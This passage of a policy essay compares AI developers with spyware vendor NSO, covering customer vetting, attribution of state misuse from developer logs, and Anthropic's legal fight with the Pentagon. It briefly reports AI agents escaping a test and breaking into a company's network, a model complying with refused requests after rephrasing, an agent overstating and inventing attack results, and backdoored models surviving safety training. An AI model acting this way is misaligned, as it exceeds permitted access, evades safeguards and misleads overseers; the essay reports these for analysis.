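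The case for screening investment is stronger for some AI companies than for others. A spyware vendor is small enough for one investor to rescue, as American buyers did with NSO. Leading Chinese AI developers have other sources of money. They sustain heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, according to an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The Atlantic Council would limit the screening to "offensive AI capabilities". These are hard to separate from general coding ability in a model like Mythos, but easy to recognise in a start-up that packages a general model as a hacking tool for intelligence agencies. Such a firm is small, needs capital and has one purpose, so the spyware lesson applies to it almost unchanged. Ordinary users would notice nothing,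 because the burden would fall on investors.

The last recommendation is to act with allies. Spyware escaped controls through countries that had not joined the Wassenaar Arrangement or that enforced it loosely, so wider agreement could have closed gaps. The United States needs allies less for AI, at least while American companies make the most capable models, because it can give orders directly to the sellers. Allies could still help by telling those sellers who owns companies registered in allied countries, but they can do nothing about a model that a Chinese developer lets anyone download.

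An alliance to keep Chinese buyers out would also be easier to build if its members could count on keeping their own access. In June 2026 the US order cut off friendly countries along with everybody else. A month later a member of Singapore's parliament asked how the country would secure access to frontier models and how much of a lag it could tolerate. The digital ministry replied that such access was helpful for specific uses such as advanced research (MDDI, 2026). In a letter of 3 August, five Democrats warned that unpredictable restrictions would push allies towards Chinese models (U.S. Senate, 2026). They noted that the share price of one Chinese laboratory, already on the Entity List, roughly doubled after the June suspension.

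### How the sellers check

NSO says it turns away buyers over human rights concerns, investigates reports of misuse and cuts off offenders. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* reports that the company suspended or terminated six government customers over 2022 and 2023, at a stated cost of $57 million. In 2024 it opened three investigations. It dropped one customer, made another accept human rights training and closer monitoring, and said nothing about the third. It also said it had refused more than $20 million of new business that year.

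The report on 2025 has no such numbers and doesn't mention any country where NSO operates. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now called it "window dressing" and said abuses had continued after similar earlier reports. The earlier figures didn't identify customers, so outsiders could not tell whether NSO had dropped the worst offenders or only those researchers had already exposed.

AI developers use different checks for different products.

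| Service | Main check | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | Human rights review, by NSO's account | Government agencies |
| Claude, ordinary account | A phone number | Most of the public outside restricted countries |
| Claude, certain functions | Government identity document and a selfie | Individuals who pass |
| Mythos | Anthropic's approval of the organisation | Selected organisations |
| OpenAI's models for security work | Verified identity | People and teams who defend networks |

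One phone number can verify up to three Claude accounts, according to a help page from Anthropic. If Alibaba's alleged 25,000 accounts all passed that check, the operators needed fewer than 8,400 numbers, which is no great obstacle for a business that opens accounts for a living. Document checks are harder to fake. Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026, and it refuses photocopies, digital licences and student cards. An outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies. TechRadar reported that some users worried about what would happen to their data. OpenAI also asks for identity documents occasionally and allows no exceptions, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

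Anthropic itself picked the customers for Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first members included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which all maintain software that many others rely on. Institutions in about 15 countries eventually took part, including some in Japan and South Korea, according to Fortune (2026). Organisations that do security or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is also open to individuals and lets verified users make requests about hacking that its filters might otherwise block.

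### What an identity says about intent

Glasswing's checks can work because a member's identity is evidence of how it will use the model. A browser maker that asks for a flaw-finding model has its own browser to repair, and it would lose a great deal if the public caught it attacking someone else's. A dishonest employee or a stolen password could still lead to misuse, but there are few enough members for Anthropic to ask each one what it is working on.

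NSO could be sure who its customers were without knowing whom they would target, since the same agency might use spyware against a trafficker or a journalist. Vetting failed in spyware mainly for this reason, and the lesson applies even more strongly to AI, because a developer can learn even less from the passport of a stranger who wants a chatbot. If a chatbot had 200 million users and one in 10,000 meant to commit a crime, that would be 20,000 people, and nearly all of them could produce a valid document.

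Identity checks on the general public can make bans harder to evade. A proxy network that loses an account today needs only a new phone number to open another. If every account required an identity document and a matching face, opening 25,000 accounts would take 25,000 willing people or a lot of good forgeries. Universal checks would also have reduced the effect of the June order, because Anthropic could have used passports on file to identify Americans and keep serving them.

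Checking every user's identity would create a store of identity documents and photographs covering a good part of the world's population. People without papers would lose access, and so would people with good reasons to hide their names, such as a dissident asking how to secure a phone. Slowing down distillers doesn't seem to justify this harm, when checks on behaviour can achieve some of the same effect. Identity checks are easier to justify for the few functions that could do serious damage, which is roughly where Anthropic has put them.

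Restricting those functions sometimes hurts defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network. According to the senators, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because leading American ones refused too many of its requests. Verified access is meant for this situation, but a company needs to have it before the break-in.

Customer checks don't work for the Chinese alternative, because an open-weight model has no customer list. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that anyone can rename such a model and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. It also reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran the model on a private machine, no seller could have checked who was using it.

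Open-weight models also limit how long a restricted tier is useful. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The House committee estimates that removing that model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to vetted users in April, so the Glasswing members had about five months to find and repair flaws before anyone with a suitable computer could look for them too.

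## Who can deny what

NSO has always known who its customers were, but for years it said it did not know whom they spied on. If outsiders can't disprove such a claim, the company has plausible deniability, meaning it can credibly disown an act it caused or profited from. Its customers can have plausible deniability too.

### Three denials

A state can disown an act it carried out through a private provider. Finding Pegasus on the Belgrade rector's phone, for example, doesn't by itself show which of NSO's dozens of customers put it there. A provider can disown what its customer did, as NSO does. With AI, either the state or the provider can also say that an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, did something nobody had asked for.

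Any of these denials may be true. To test one, an investigator has to know who holds records of the act and who can force that party to hand them over. *The Upstream Blind Spot*, a paper on Pegasus and the infrastructure of surveillance, argues that private surveillance markets spread responsibility across companies and governments and so limit oversight. The vendor may tell an investigator that only the customer has the data, and the customer can refuse to answer on national security grounds.

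### Who operated Pegasus

A pro-democracy activist sued NSO in Thailand over an infected phone. In September 2024 the company told the court that it "does not operate or utilize its products" and that its government clients do. Two months later a court in California released sworn depositions by NSO executives, which WhatsApp had obtained in its own lawsuit against the company.

The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses* reports testimony from NSO executives. Yaron Shohat, NSO's chief operating officer at the time of the WhatsApp hacks and later its chief executive, testified that NSO and its system, not customers, installed Pegasus. Ramon Eshkar, a vice president, testified that NSO obtained the WhatsApp accounts that Pegasus used and controlled the servers that infected the phones and delivered the stolen data. WhatsApp's lawyers concluded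 from the testimony of NSO's own staff that the customer's role was "minimal".

Gil Lainer, an NSO spokesperson, replied that only clients operate the system and that neither NSO nor its employees can see the intelligence it gathers. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a customer who enters a phone number has chosen the victim even if NSO's machines do everything after that, and NSO could run the servers without its staff reading what passes through them. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now thought the testimony suggested that NSO might have access to the data, but she didn't claim to know what the company knew about targets beforehand. Poland's prime minister made a firmer allegation of access in December 2026. NSO also says it investigates misuse, which would be difficult without a record of whom a customer had targeted, whether NSO keeps that record or has to ask for it.

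In *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited*, Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 20 December 2024 that NSO had broken federal and state hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO seemed to accept that its modified version of WhatsApp had sent the messages that installed Pegasus and had retrieved information from the phones. It argued that its clients, not NSO, had obtained that information. Hamilton did not decide who operated the system, but she rejected the argument because the federal law also covers anyone who conspires in the offence. The ruling made NSO's denial much less useful in court, though it did not show that the denial was false.

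Hamilton might have learned more if NSO had obeyed her orders. *Landmark summary judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp*, by WhatsApp's lawyers at Davis Polk, explains that she had told NSO to produce the code showing how Pegasus worked, and that Israeli secrecy rules did not excuse it from complying. NSO offered the code from a single server, and only Israeli citizens in Israel could look at it. As a penalty, Hamilton treated it as established that NSO had deliberately used WhatsApp's Californian servers, which the missing code might have settled. WhatsApp wanted a similar penalty on how customers used Pegasus, but she was able to rule without one.

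Few other plaintiffs could have taken a case against NSO this far. By then American judges had dismissed three suits against NSO by foreigners, including one by journalists in El Salvador, mainly because the events had taken place abroad. Apple dropped its suit in September 2024, and Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group* reports that Apple feared having to reveal its security work. Pegasus code had passed through WhatsApp's servers in California 43 times in May 2019, and WhatsApp's owner could pay for five years of litigation.

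The lesson from Pegasus is that a vendor's claim of ignorance deserves little weight until an opponent has examined its records. Such an examination is possible because the vendor runs part of the operation and therefore has records.

### Ordinary accounts on the developer's computers

That condition clearly holds for AI that customers use over the internet, because the developer can usually log users' requests and the AI's responses. A spy agency that opens an ordinary account leaves a copy of its work with a foreign company.

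Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it found, informed the authorities and warned some of the affected organisations. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

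Anthropic did not support that attribution with evidence outsiders could check. It named no victims, published no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own networks, and did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state. Readers had to trust a company that also used the case to argue that defenders need its models. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude, so its estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work may leave out work the attackers did elsewhere.

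Anthropic's latest account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is much more detailed. It covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and for many of them it gives fake account names, web addresses and other traces. It also grades several of its conclusions about who was responsible.

| Operation | Who Anthropic thinks was behind it | Stated confidence |
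|---|---|---|
| Influence campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | High |
| Two units that built surveillance tools in Iran | Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies | High |
| Daily briefings on Chinese dissidents and foreign media | A contractor with Chinese government clients, and not a state body | Medium |
| Profiling and recruitment aimed at Uyghurs in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security, and not a state body | Low |
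| About 70 fake news sites, many of whose articles favoured the Congolese government | Unknown customers; no evidence that a government directed it | None given |

Anthropic was least sure about a state's involvement when a contractor may have been using the account on the state's behalf. Its records show what the account holder typed, which doesn't always reveal who was paying them. A state that wants to deny involvement can still hire a contractor, much as it could before AI.

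The records can still reveal a lot, as the UAE campaign shows. Its operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and drafted testimony for the UN Human Rights Council that never mentioned the UAE. The campaign would have been hard to trace from that output alone, but the operator's file of standing instructions to Claude named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic couldn't confirm that anyone delivered the testimony.

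Other operators gave themselves away in similar ways. Iranian propagandists hid behind foreign phone numbers but mentioned their institutions and job titles in conversation. One user in a Chinese operation told Claude they were an information security officer for the state. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that probably originated in China and asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, which revealed how the operation tried to stay hidden.

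In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign behind a supposed research centre in Latin America and an Iranian campaign that used invented journalists. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the centre's local employees apparently had no idea they were working for Russians, so questioning them would not have exposed the arrangement, but the reports did. Spyware investigators can use traces on a phone to show what somebody did to a victim, but they rarely get drafts that show what an operator told their boss.

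Commercial surveillance firms can also lose their secrecy when they use another company's AI. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform, still at the pilot stage, to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. Anthropic could see what its customer was doing, and it traced the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, or to someone acting for it. S2T is apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, in a business close to NSO's.

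### How far to trust the developers' accounts

The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the claims in Anthropic's September report "cannot be verified". The complaint is fair for many of the attributions, since only Anthropic has the conversations, but some details have outside support. Microsoft had already described part of one Russian espionage operation in July. S2T's platform resembled a product in a leaked brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported on in 2023. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an operation in Kenya.

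OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on Russian accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" and is based in Israel. The institute rejected OpenAI's claims in August 2026, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Outsiders can't read the chats in OpenAI's records that would settle the dispute. However, researchers whom the institute presented as its own said they were not affiliated with it, and anyone can ask them to confirm this.

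Google is better placed to check its own conclusions. The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) drew on use of Gemini, Google's model, and on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for the victims. A company with both can compare what an attacker asked the model for with what happened on the victim's network. The November 2026 edition, which also covers misuse of other companies' tools, describes what Google called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' tools gave up stealth for speed and left traces that were easy to notice. "Russian-speaking" is a cautious label, because many criminals who speak Russian don't work for the Russian government.

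A single developer usually has only part of the evidence. Attackers seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use several AI models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). The account holder may also not be the attacker. In one criminal case that Anthropic described, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so the legitimate owner's account would have appeared to be attacking other organisations. An accused customer can therefore claim, perhaps truthfully, that someone stole the key.

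AI also makes a state's denial more believable to anyone without the developer's logs. Investigators used to treat great skill as a sign of government involvement. Anthropic says this is no longer reliable, because lone operators now run campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. A ministry can therefore more easily blame a hobbyist, and the logs become more important for disproving that claim.

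Developers have had little to lose by publishing what they found. Anthropic doesn't allow access from Iran, and OpenAI doesn't allow it from Russia, so neither risked losing a valuable government customer by reporting on those countries. NSO, by contrast, would have to expose the agencies that provide all its income. The UAE was a somewhat harder case because it is an American partner, but Anthropic still named it. A report by a developer on one of its own large government customers would be a much better test of whether developers are willing to publish such findings.

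Logging also weakens the developer's own denial, though it doesn't prove that anyone was paying attention. Claude refused some requests from Chinese security bodies, then complied when the user rephrased them. In another operation, it complied over many sessions before anyone stepped in. Anthropic can say that it failed to notice, but not that it had no way to see the activity, as NSO says of Pegasus.

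### Models inside government systems

Anthropic can say exactly that about Claude's use in military systems. The evidence comes from *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the company's lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it. On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how these deployments work.

Once Anthropic has supplied a trained model to the department or one of its main contractors, it can't read the users' prompts, change the model or shut it down. A new version reaches users only after the department and its cloud providers have tested it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The department has promised by contract to follow the usage policy, which limits what it may do with Claude. The judge found that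 Anthropic "does not have direct visibility" into the department's use and has no technical way to enforce the policy.

Anthropic's claims about Claude resemble NSO's about Pegasus, but they have survived a better test. The government had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, so it had a strong reason to look for a hidden way in. It was also the party best able to find one, because its own staff and contractors ran the systems where it would have been. It produced no evidence of one and eventually dropped the argument. NSO, by contrast, kept its code from the court. The judge in Anthropic's case relied on the company's unrebutted statements rather than an independent inspection, so the finding could still be wrong.

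By design, Anthropic knows little about how militaries use Claude, and there are good reasons for this design. No defence ministry wants a private company reading its secret plans, and a supplier that could switch off the software would be a weakness in wartime. But the design leaves the customer with the only full set of records, so someone harmed by a military use of Claude could win a court order against Anthropic and still learn almost nothing.

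A supplier can still hear about how its product is used. An Anthropic executive asked a defence software vendor about Claude's use in a particular operation. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the model's reliability, the legality of the operation or something else, and Anthropic later told the department that it had no objection to the use. The department nevertheless listed the question among its reasons for calling Anthropic hostile, which may lead other suppliers to decide that it's safer not to ask about use.

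Even if Anthropic could see everything done with Claude, an American agency would not appear in its threat reports. Those reports cover breaches of the company's rules, and by January 2026 the rules were looser for military users than for the public. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. An American unit may therefore be within Anthropic's terms when it uses Claude to break into networks, which is a violation for an Iranian unit.

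Congress, an inspector general or a court could ask the department for its records, though secrecy rules would keep most of the answers from the public. A contract could make this easier by requiring the department to keep full logs and let an independent inspector with security clearance read them. Claude Gov already scores every prompt, so some record-keeping is evidently practical. The developer still could not see secret plans, but someone other than the user could check a denial.

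### Models without a provider

When a customer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer has no records of that use. In the closest case in Anthropic's September report, a consultant probably based in Bamako used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks, and the finished version uses models that run locally. Anthropic banned the consultant's account but acknowledged that the ban did not affect the platform.

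Anthropic therefore knows a good deal about how the system works but nothing about whom the service uses it to watch. It learned about the system only because the consultant used Claude for the engineering. As open-weight models get better at programming, builders will have less need for an account with an American company. Some already divide the work between Claude and other models. A Chinese military researcher, for example, used Claude to write targeting software and connected that software to a model on a private network.

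The developer of an open-weight model can truthfully say it doesn't know what a user did, but this proves nothing about the user. Only the user's machines, and sometimes the victim's, hold evidence. A break-in may leave traces on the victim's network, as Google's automated attackers did. A state that only sorts through files it already holds can deny doing so as long as its staff keep quiet.

### When nobody gave the order

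Pegasus infects the phone whose number the customer enters, so neither NSO nor its customers can plausibly say that the software picked a journalist by itself. Private military contractors are a better precedent for AI agents, because a government can claim that a hired guard fired against orders. Investigators can question the guard and any witnesses, but with an AI agent they have to depend much more on logs.

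Agents sometimes act in ways nobody wanted, as OpenAI's did in the July 2026 break-in. The risk grows when they work with little supervision, as the court in Anthropic's case noted. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk from actions its models take largely on their own as low but not negligible.

Blaming the AI is still often a poor excuse. In the Chinese campaign of 2025, Claude did most of the tactical work, but people chose the targets, approved the step from scouting a network to attacking it, and decided which data to take. Those people are responsible for the campaign, even though Claude worked for hours between their decisions.

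Standing instructions are a harder case. Anthropic described a group aligned with an Iranian opposition movement that shared an agent with a long-term memory. Members used the memory to store approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection, and the agent kept producing propaganda without a person directing each session. The people who wrote the instructions caused the posts but may never have seen a particular one, so they could honestly deny it. That is a reason to keep records of the instructions as well as the output.

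An investigator needs the system's log of what an agent did, because the agent's own report may be wrong. In the 2025 campaign Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. For an ordinary account the developer holds the log, but it has a stake in what the log shows, which may include a fault in the model. In a classified system the customer holds it. If a ministry using such a system blamed Claude for a wrongful strike, Anthropic would have no records of its own and might need the ministry's to clear its name, whereas NSO had records that threatened its denial.

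### How the lesson changes with the deployment

The lesson from Pegasus, to distrust a vendor's claim of ignorance until someone has examined its records, depends on where the software runs.

| Deployment | Who has the main records | Who can get them | Does the spyware lesson apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | NSO and its customer | A court with power over NSO, after a long fight | This is where the lesson comes from |
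| AI over the internet | The developer | Courts and authorities with power over the developer, which may also publish findings by choice | It holds for the developer, which could have looked; it reverses for a state, which the developer may expose |
| AI inside government systems | The government and its contractors | Congress, inspectors or courts, within secrecy rules | It fails for the developer, which really can't see; the government's own denial still needs checking |
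| Open-weight model on the user's computers | The user, and sometimes the victim | Whoever has power over the user | It has no counterpart, because no provider takes part in the use |

States can choose among these arrangements, and each new threat report gives them a reason to avoid ordinary accounts. The operators Anthropic and OpenAI have exposed were willing to describe their work to a foreign company's chatbot. More careful agencies will probably accept a somewhat weaker model that runs on their own machines, and the developers' reports will then increasingly cover careless operators.

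## Limits on use and the supplier's power to refuse

A state that runs a model on its own machines can keep its records from the developer, but it still depends on the developer for the next version. Rulers worried about this kind of dependence long before software existed.

### Machiavelli's complaint

In chapter 12 of *The Prince*, written in about 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli called hired soldiers useless and dangerous. He argued that mercenaries won't die for pay alone, so they serve happily in peacetime and leave when war comes. Able captains worried him more, because they want power for themselves. Milan hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice, but after beating the Venetians at Caravaggio in 1448, he joined them against Milan. Another captain, Carmagnola, won battles for Venice but then lost his enthusiasm. The Venetians no longer expected to win with him, but they feared losing the land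 he had taken if they dismissed him, so they executed him.

Michael Mallett, a historian of Italy's mercenary captains, thought Machiavelli exaggerated their unreliability, since Italian states often kept the same captains for years and got decent service from them. The worry has lasted anyway, and it combines separate fears that a supplier will change sides, withdraw or set conditions.

Modern states have had military suppliers rebel, leave and refuse requests. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a mercenary company that Russia had paid to fight in Ukraine, seized a military headquarters in Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow. Afghanistan's air force relied on American contractors to maintain its Black Hawk helicopters and struggled to keep them flying after the contractors left in 2021. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, his company's satellite internet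 service, to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

Security vetting helps protect a buyer from a supplier that may change sides, while a long notice period or a second supplier helps if the supplier may leave. Conditions on use are easier to handle if the supplier states them before the sale, because the buyer can then go elsewhere. Ukraine, by contrast, learned of Musk's condition only when it needed the service.

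In 2026 the US government dealt with a supplier that set conditions, and treated it as one that might change sides.

### The two clauses Anthropic kept

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction in its usage policy and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all of them except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to early March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found the tone of these exchanges respectful throughout.

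Amodei gave a different kind of reason for each limit. He said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

A limit to "lawful" use would still permit a good deal in both areas. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review most such weapons and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not ban them. American agencies have also bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the barred purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic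 as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the two sides disagreed mostly about who should decide which uses to allow.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply what the country needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that they can't do without it.

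Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Both men allowed up to six months for the change, and Trump threatened criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time. The government evidently feared that Anthropic might stop supplying it, although Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

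The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had used two statutes, section 3252 of title 10 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). Challenges to a designation under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one there and one in San Francisco.

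Neither statute supported a ban as wide as Hegseth's announcement. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told the San Francisco court that under section 3252 contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department. The lawyers said contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

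### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. By OpenAI's published account, the contract lets the department use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. A few days later, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud, where it runs its own safety filters, and assigns staff with security clearances to the work.

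These limits cover nearly the same uses as Anthropic's, but the weapons clause follows the government's rules, so the contract permits any autonomous weapon that those rules permit. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so the department can't loosen the clause by rewriting a directive.

In a leaked memo, Amodei told his employees that the filters were "safety theater". He had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. If the filters work as described, OpenAI has more practical power to stop a forbidden use than Anthropic ever had, because Anthropic cannot see or change Claude once the department has it. That would mean the Pentagon accepted a supplier that can block requests as they arrive and penalised one that could rely only on a written promise.

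### The ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Her order covered Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation.

Lin first concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, said that Anthropic's risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the department had accepted the usage limits for two years and, during that time, had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The government had also told her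 that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, a danger that signing would not have removed.

Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as a rule about covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She noted the government's concession that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

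The procedure was also poor. The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The law requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth's letters to six committees didn't discuss any. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations beforehand, and Lin thought the company could easily have corrected Michael's belief that it could disable Claude during an operation.

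The government's later conduct also weakened its case. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying the model. Lin saw no sign that officials really considered the company a saboteur.

Her account of the motive is persuasive for Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, which denounced Anthropic as "woke" and arrogant. It is less persuasive for the designation, because Hegseth had threatened that penalty on 24 February if Anthropic rejected the clause, and Anthropic rejected it. Amodei's refusal and public criticism came in the same statement, so we can't tell from the timing which one provoked the government.

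Lin left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic, and Anthropic had never claimed otherwise.

### The ruling for the government

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts interfere in military procurement during an active conflict.

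On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The 2018 act defines the risk more broadly than section 3252, covering "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the definition concerns the company's conduct and requires no bad motive.

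Anthropic had argued that it has no switch to turn Claude off. Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

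Katsas found no retaliation because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential. He also excused the lack of advance notice. The department had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had rejected the reply in June. Katsas therefore saw no reason to think an earlier hearing would have ended differently. He let Hegseth make a "clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude.

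Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the statute, "manipulate" appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that these neighboring terms limit its meaning to deliberate, deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She also pointed out that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

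| Issue | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Does it require covert or hostile conduct? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice before the penalty | Required, since the government showed no urgency | Not required, given the need for speed |
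| Result | Designation and wider bans set aside | Designation upheld |

The rulings can both be right about the definitions, since Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But the rulings conflict over motive and notice.

They also differ over what testing can achieve. Lin relied on the department's own tests of each new version. Katsas had a point that a department can't stay on an old version forever, and that tests may miss behaviour a developer has deliberately hidden. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model can learn to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, and that standard safety training may fail to remove that behaviour. But this is equally true of OpenAI's and Google's models, and every developer trains its models to decline some requests. If these traits are enough to make a supplier a risk, the statute hardly limits whom the secretary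 can designate.

Anthropic made much the same argument on 13 October, when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority used a dictionary to define key terms when the legislative history points to a narrower threat. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among the request's supporters.

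The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the label under the 2018 act stays in force and Claude stays out of the department's supply chain.

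### The case for government control

The argument against a supplier's limits is partly about democracy:

1. People who answer to voters should decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out.
2. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses takes over part of that decision.
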